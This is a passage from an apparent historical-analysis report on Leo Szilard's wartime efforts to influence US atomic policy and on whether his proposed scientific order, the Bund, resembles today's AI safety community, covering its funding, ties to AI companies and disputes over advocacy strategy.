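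Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer each from the Army and the Navy. It met the scientists on 21 October. They had intended to ask only for the government's approval and raise the money privately. When the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed, Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with further experiments. Adamson told them that it usually took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner replied politely that in that case perhaps the Army's budget could be cut, and Adamson let them have the $2,000.

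The full $6,000 arrived in the spring of 1940. Szilard recalled that from the previous June until then, nobody in the United States had run an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium. The committee was slow, and so were some of the scientists. Enrico Fermi had been unenthusiastic about a crash programme, and the head of physics at Columbia thought nothing useful could happen before the autumn.

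In February 1940 Szilard tried to put pressure on the government. He sent a paper on the graphite system to the *Physical Review* and planned to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action. Einstein and Sachs passed the message on, and Briggs held another meeting in April, after first trying to exclude Szilard and Fermi on grounds of secrecy. In June, Briggs convened a technical group that included both men, but opened its meeting by announcing that the group would dissolve at the end of the day. He explained that if the project failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens.

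Szilard had unusual access to officials for a man without a university post, but he had no way to make them act.

### Bush and the official channels

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran a research institute in Washington, managed this much better. In 1940 he lined up support in the military, Congress and the White House for a new committee on weapons research that would report directly to Roosevelt, then got his approval in less than ten minutes. In his memoirs, which Lerangis quotes, Bush agreed with critics who called this "an end run" around established channels.

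Once in charge, Bush closed that route to others. When a scientist in England urged Conant, Bush's deputy and the president of Harvard, to speed up work on fission, Conant ended the conversation because the complaint was "out of channels". When the American physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed the same case, Bush told him that he, Bush, "was running the show." Bush commissioned a report on fission, then a second report to review the first. He went to Roosevelt in 1941 only after the British officially sent their finding that a bomb was possible by the end of 1943, and he secured the money in one meeting.

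Lerangis is fair to Bush here. Many people were bringing Bush proposals that they said were vital to the war, and he could hardly direct a large organization if its members kept going around him. But official control also had a drawback. Harold Urey, who was working on uranium 235, had orders not to discuss with Szilard and Fermi how to prepare it in quantity. As a result, according to Szilard, no physicist could tell the American government that a uranium 235 bomb was practical until the British did. This is good evidence for Szilard's faith in open discussion, although it involves a problem in physics.

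### Byrnes, the Franck Report and the petition

In March 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt on the danger of an arms race with Russia. He argued that only "the small group of scientists who are actively engaged in this work" could judge what atomic weapons would be like in a few years. He proposed a modest remedy, a cabinet subcommittee to which the scientists could bring recommendations. Roosevelt died before the memorandum reached him. Szilard then reached Truman's White House through a Kansas City connection and was sent to Spartanburg, South Carolina, to see James Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state.

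Szilard warned Byrnes that using the bomb might start the arms race. Byrnes replied that, according to General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project for the Army, Russia had no uranium. He also thought a show of American strength might make Russia more manageable, which left Szilard "completely flabbergasted". Byrnes asked how Congress could be expected to pay for atomic research if it saw no results from the two billion dollars already spent.

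Szilard was right about Russia's prospects, but he later conceded that keeping the bomb secret would have been pointless, because governments do not form a policy until they are under pressure. Byrnes had seen the political side of the problem sooner. Lerangis quotes Byrnes as saying that Szilard's "general demeanor and his desire to participate in policymaking" made a bad impression.

The visit infuriated the Army. To calm things down, Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, appointed a committee under the physicist James Franck to consider whether and how to use the bomb. Szilard's breach of the rules helped create an official channel. The Franck Report of June 1945 advised demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese without mass slaughter. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that a panel of four senior scientists, Oppenheimer,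 Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, rejected this advice. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

Szilard thought the report's case rested on expediency, so he drafted a petition on moral grounds. In the version of 3 July, the signers asked the president not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Szilard remembered about 53 signatures, while the editors of his reminiscences give 59. A milder version of 17 July allowed for the bombs' use if Japan had refused surrender terms announced in detail, but the signers still asked the president to weigh his moral responsibilities first. The editors count 70 signatures on this version, which matches the National Archives copy of Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), with his name and 69 others. Other counts range from 68 to 71, depending partly on whether they include Szilard. The museum's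 range of 65 to 150 covers all the drafts, at Chicago and Oak Ridge.

Teller meant to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply that kind of political pressure. Franck and several others would sign only if it went through official channels, and Szilard reluctantly agreed. Compton passed it to the Army, which delivered it to Groves on 25 July. Groves kept it until 1 August, when Truman was still abroad. A War Department official then filed it, and Truman never saw it.

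### Why Bush succeeded

Lerangis attributes the difference mainly to organization. Bush understood Washington, had a strong position there, and employed people who were used to a hierarchy. Szilard could collect signatures but had no leverage. Lerangis adds that Bush confined himself to developing weapons and generally left policy to generals and statesmen. He calls Bush's circle "the anti-Bund", a well-organized group of technical people with no ambition to govern.

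These explanations have opposite implications for the Bund. If influence depended on organization, Szilard needed something like a Bund and suffered for not having one. But if it depended on deference, a Bund would have done even worse than he did, because officials who disliked one physicist's interest in policy would hardly have welcomed a disciplined order that claimed to represent the state.

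Lerangis probably overstates how far Bush stayed out of policy. Lerangis himself reports that Roosevelt put Bush and Conant in the small group he would consult on how to use any new weapon. Both men also sat on the Interim Committee, which considered the use of the bomb in 1945. They had a say in policy because elected leaders had invited them, and those leaders could dismiss them. Bush's circle was fairly similar in its methods to the informal version of the Bund, since it was a small group of acquaintances who got their start by bypassing the established channels.

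Bernstein puts more weight on Szilard himself. Szilard wrote on a wartime security form that his hobby was "baiting the brass", and Groves once wanted to imprison him. Szilard valued his independence and did not seek seats on federal advisory committees. Officials did not seek him out either, because they could not have controlled him.

Szilard's manner surely did some harm, and his foreign birth kept him off an official body in 1940. But Bush also rebuffed Lawrence, an eminent American. The Franck Report went through the proper channel and failed, and so did the petition. A more tactful Szilard might have got his graphite sooner, but he would probably not have changed the decision about Japan. Official standing seems to have mattered most. Bush, who had the British report, also had a stronger case in 1941 than Szilard had in 1939.

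### Whether the episode tests the Bund

The wartime record is only a partial test of Szilard's plan, because no order existed. The government had hired the scientists as adults for a war, and they had no shared upbringing or duty to act together. A defender of the Bund could say that they failed for that reason, and that a disciplined order would have taken a united position in 1945.

But the order might not have expressed Szilard's views. Compton forwarded the petition along with a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory. He reported that they strongly favoured a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb. If the order's cells had voted for that, a loyal member would have had to drop the petition.

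Szilard came closest to trying out the Bund in the autumn of 1961, when he asked the Ford Foundation to fund a National Society of Fellows. Its members, drawn partly from the Kennedy administration, would have educated and influenced senior officials. Bernstein describes the proposal as a return to Szilard's old idea of a Bund, which he describes as small groups of intellectuals working as "think tanks", but he does not quote Szilard making that link. The society would have had members inside the government from the beginning, which the scientists of 1939 lacked, and its role would have been limited to influence. Szilard sought support from Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, and others, but the foundation turned him down.

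## Is the Bund a good analogue for AI safety communities?

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence often mention Szilard as the physicist who foresaw the bomb, kept secrets and warned a president. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of his Bund with the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, institutes, funders and campaigners who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The comparison below is this report's own. It is worth making because some critics now describe that community as a small, clever set of people who recruit the young and expect to save the world, and Szilard had roughly such a group in mind.

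### Szilard as a precedent

MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a 72-page case study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is one of the oldest organizations concerned with AI risk. People had cited Szilard as someone who predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced its risk, and Grace wanted to know whether this was true and whether it held lessons for AI. At the time, MIRI was also asking whether the world's elites could handle the arrival of human-level AI, and its supporters searched books for evidence, including Rhodes's history of the bomb. Rob Bensinger's *New report* (2015) repeated the announcement for readers of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI.

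Grace found that Szilard's main predictions held up, but that his secret 1934 patent on the chain reaction neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His later campaign to withhold results probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone, but it may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. The letter to Roosevelt led to a committee, which does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. None of these conclusions mentions AI, and MIRI noted that nobody had separately vetted them.

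According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), Szilard's case was meant to test sceptics' suggestion that work on AI risk belongs to a class of efforts that hardly ever succeed. In such efforts, the problem is new, leading scientists are unconcerned, the prediction is complicated and the remedy has few other uses. People get little feedback along the way and start fifteen years or more before the danger arrives. If Szilard had succeeded under these conditions, the sceptics' argument would be weaker. AI Impacts judged his patent "a reasonably good example" of the class.

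Grace's findings are discouraging because Szilard's patent achieved little. Withholding results achieved more, but that began in 1939, only six years before the bomb. Szilard did better once physicists knew about fission and war was close, which is not the situation AI Impacts wanted to learn about.

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace put similar questions to a historian of nuclear secrecy. Wellerstein thought it was reasonable for physicists in 1934 to treat Szilard as a bit of a crank. The patent assumed a reaction in which one neutron releases several, and nobody knew of such a reaction. Szilard planned to start his search with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. But five years of thinking about the problem prepared him to see what fission meant as soon as he heard of it. The most useful, if modest, lesson for people who worked on AI risk early is probably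 that their work may leave them better prepared than anyone else, even if their first ideas are mostly wrong.

Wellerstein also doubted that the letter to Roosevelt affected when the bomb was built, since the real push came from the British. Many later comparisons ignore this. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that the letter "precipitated the launch of the Manhattan Project". He compares today's AI researchers, who raise alarms about the systems they are racing to build, with the bomb's scientists, who felt powerless to limit its use. This comparison is sounder than his history, but it concerns employees of a large project, not an order like the Bund.

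*Are you really in a race?* treats Szilard's story as a cautionary tale. Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941, and Hitler decided against one in June 1942, so for most of the war the Americans had no rival to race. AI developers who hurry because a rival might get there first could be making the same mistake. Szilard, though, could hardly have known in 1939 what Hitler would decide three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) values the bomb's history because we know so little about how technologies such as AI will develop. That is a good reason to study the case, but it also makes it hard to tell which parts will apply to AI.

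Lerangis comes closest to connecting the Bund itself with the present. His Palladium essay ends with today's technologists, though it doesn't mention AI. He writes that many of them hope to change society through technology and so avoid politics, but "when you have a useful tool, politics will come to you." He wonders what would have happened if Szilard had been able to run his own Manhattan Project. Lerangis and Samo Burja concluded in a separate report that to affect such decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker." Some people who feared advanced AI have in effect tried this by starting companies to build it.

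### What the two have in common

Szilard failed to establish the Bund in 1930, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, succeeded in founding the AI safety community. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one speaker recalls that the journalist Cade Metz was amazed that Yudkowsky had set out in the early 2000s to create a community alert to the dangers of AI, "and then actually did it."

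Like the Bund, this community looks for people while they are young. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes a meeting of the revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning, has supplied much of AI safety's money and talent. The club's president was in the class of 2029, so he was presumably a first-year student. But the meeting, with its cheap pizza and talk of careers, was very different from Szilard's "education in close association". Students wander in and decide whether to return, without being selected as the "best".

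The sense of mission is much closer to Szilard's. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article, traces the field to the idea that "a small group of very smart people can save the world" without help or permission. Szilard credited his mother's stories with giving him almost exactly this ambition. His phrase about a "religious and scientific spirit" also has a parallel. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares academics' old distrust of the field to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion."

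Members also hold important posts, as Lerangis says the Bund's members were meant to. The main source for this is a hostile one, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor 2025), published in the same magazine as Lerangis's essay. Landau-Taylor writes that members of the coalition were "staffing key positions in the U.S. and British governments." His best example is Jason Matheny, who researched existential risk at Oxford and went on to lead the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the American government. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, gave RAND $10.5 million for work on AI governance, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Landau-Taylor's explanation is that organized young people with the right skills often gain power if they pursue it for decades.

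This shows a network helping its members get influential jobs, as alumni associations and political parties also do. It would be a Bund only if the members took instructions in those jobs, and Landau-Taylor offers no evidence that they do.

### Money, companies and open quarrels

None of these accounts describes a vow, a cell or a common rule of life, and the people involved disagree about whether they form a group. Landau-Taylor's essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, drew many replies on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. One commenter called the idea of a single "doomer" movement a rhetorical trick and doubted that one coherent safety plan was possible or desirable. Another objected that most policy organizations were not trying to slow AI down, but wanted transparency, more safety research and groundwork for international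 agreements. Some thought extra time would allow technical progress, while others had grown pessimistic about what even a hundred extra years would achieve.

AI safety communities also argue in public, where a hostile reader can quote them. Szilard wanted people who thought independently, and a public forum may encourage that better than a closed order would have.

Loose networks can still produce conformity. In the same thread, a commenter complained that many people who expect human-level AI soon are repeating arguments they never worked through. The commenter had asked more than five funders about enhancing human intelligence, and all of them had dismissed it because AI would arrive first. If this is typical, money can have some of the effect that Szilard expected from a shared upbringing, because a person who needs a grant has a reason to accept the funders' assumptions.

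The clearest difference from the Bund is wealth. Many AI safety researchers work for the companies that build the most advanced systems, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were aiming for share sales that might break records. Employees who own stock could presumably become very rich. They may be sincere, but they can't answer suspicion as the Bund could have, by saying they have nothing to gain. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said in a survey of seventeen experts that Transformer cites that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when these lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

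The AI companies have no counterpart in Szilard's plan. According to Landau-Taylor, DeepMind's founder met its first investor at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and got a seat on its board. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing arguments about safety. Effective altruist conferences invited the companies to recruit from 2015 onwards, so a movement that drew people in through fear of AI also supplied the companies with staff. *What just happened?*, written from inside the field, similarly charges that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, helped the three leading companies advance, until the distinction between safety work and other AI research lost most of its meaning.

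Szilard himself is a better analogue than the Bund for AI safety communities that help build the technology they fear. He feared the atomic bomb, urged the government to build it, and helped Fermi construct the first reactor. The Bund would have guided public affairs without building anything.

The Cold War may offer an even closer parallel. Matias's *Strange Stability* (2026) reviews the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, about the experts who shaped nuclear policy. In Wilson's account, these experts advised the government, argued for arms control in public and worked for weapons-makers in private, gaining money and power. Matias read the book with a bingo card of features that could apply to AI in 2026. One square was for technologists who say that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society. The comparison requires only advisers who are paid by several parties,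 not a secret plan, a founder's vision or unusual people.

The Bund's most extreme ambition does have a faint counterpart in the "pivotal act" that some people in AI safety have discussed, in which a small group would use a powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. This would bypass parliaments as thoroughly as anything Szilard proposed. But it is meant for one emergency, whereas the Bund was to keep choosing and training its successors for generations.

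### Expert network or public movement

The community's main strategic dispute is over whom to persuade. For years its members worked mostly through researchers, executives and officials they could reach directly. They kept quiet for fear that publicity about powerful AI might start a race to build it, a fear Transformer concedes was not paranoid. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned of the danger, but it also partly inspired the founding of OpenAI.

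The commentator Anton Leicht defends a version of the expert strategy. He thinks the community's best assets are its credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could ruin both. Causes that draw crowds, such as halting data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. A movement that takes up everyone's worries might also stop focusing on the risk of extinction, the reason the community exists. Leicht admits that insiders are bad at explaining themselves to outsiders and says he has no solution.

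Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, calls this "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organized groups will shape the result. One network of pro-industry political funds claims to have raised $140 million. Experts cannot match that, so they need allies who care about jobs, surveillance or their children. Transformer adds that customers, workers, investors and voters have more influence over a company than people who write research papers do. The movement is still small, though. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

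In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) rejects the insiders' caution but does not rely on crowds. He started the campaign group ControlAI's "Direct Institutional Plan", a plan to tell lawmakers and the public plainly about extinction risk and ask for binding rules. Its four steps are attention, information, persuasion and action. Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest, because people already want to stay alive and most lawmakers have never heard the argument. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign.

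Alfour gives the name "Spectre" to a dynamic, not a group, that keeps people who worry about extinction from saying so. They can find something more respectable to do instead. An investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team, and a policy expert can work at a think tank that hardly mentions extinction. Each choice is defensible, but he argues that together they left the public uninformed for ten years.

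In the first long reply to *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* on LessWrong, a commenter went through the list of 112 politicians and counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The rest sat in the House of Lords or the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. Of five MPs the commenter looked up, only one had spoken about superintelligence. A motion about chatbots that same month had 33 signatures from MPs, so the 35 might just dislike AI in general. Alfour replied that experts had been wrong to tell him politicians could not even hear about extinction.

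He seems to be right about that, but another commenter said the harder problem is winning support for a law that costs companies a lot of money. A politician can sign a vague statement after one briefing, but backing such a law requires real conviction. *Best practices already exist* reports a further success in Canada, where one ControlAI employee got a cross-party group of MPs on record. The public may be harder to persuade with the same message. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, even though campaigners were talking about extinction more. It advises using the extinction argument with lawmakers and a different one with voters.

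Szilard's experience partly supports each side. In 1945 he had expertise and access but no constituency, so Byrnes could ignore him, much as McCoy would predict. Bush had no popular following either, but he prevailed because he had official standing. Alfour's briefings most resemble what Szilard did the following winter, when he helped scientists persuade Congress to reject military control of atomic energy. None of the three strategies is a Bund, since even Leicht's experts want to advise elected governments rather than replace them.

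### Cohesion and dangerous knowledge

In 2023, heads of AI companies and leading academics signed a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, one of the field's advocacy groups. Alfour still shows it to lawmakers more often than any other evidence. In March 2026, some of the community's leading figures protested outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, an AI company. According to Transformer, the speakers included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI. One of the rally's hedged demands was that company heads commit to a pause if everyone else did too.

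Anthropic's founders had cited ideas from the same circle when they left OpenAI. A public protest against them would be a schism in an order with "inner cohesion", but in a loose network it is a fairly ordinary quarrel, and outsiders benefit from hearing it. The crowd was small and may not have spoken for the whole community, and nobody in it had any authority over Anthropic.

A single organization can discipline its own staff. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. He still campaigns on AI risk through his own non-profit.

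The other case concerns knowledge that could do harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic published the results.

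OpenAI was more guarded in September about a new model, Astra. According to Axios, the company said it would soon release Astra broadly, but that the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. At first, only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

Each company was deciding about its own findings or model. A company can restrict its own model without asking its rivals, whereas Szilard had to ask other laboratories not to publish in 1939. Nothing suggests that the wider AI safety community had a say in either decision.

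Wellerstein's account to Grace suggests where such arrangements can lead. Szilard's secrecy began with individuals, spread to the physics journals, and then passed to civilian officials and finally to the Army. Its founders expected it to be temporary, but much of it became permanent. A company's control over a discovery also lasts only until someone elsewhere makes the same one. Szilard's pact failed for that reason when Joliot-Curie's paper from Paris appeared, and a vow of silence within a Bund would not have bound him either.
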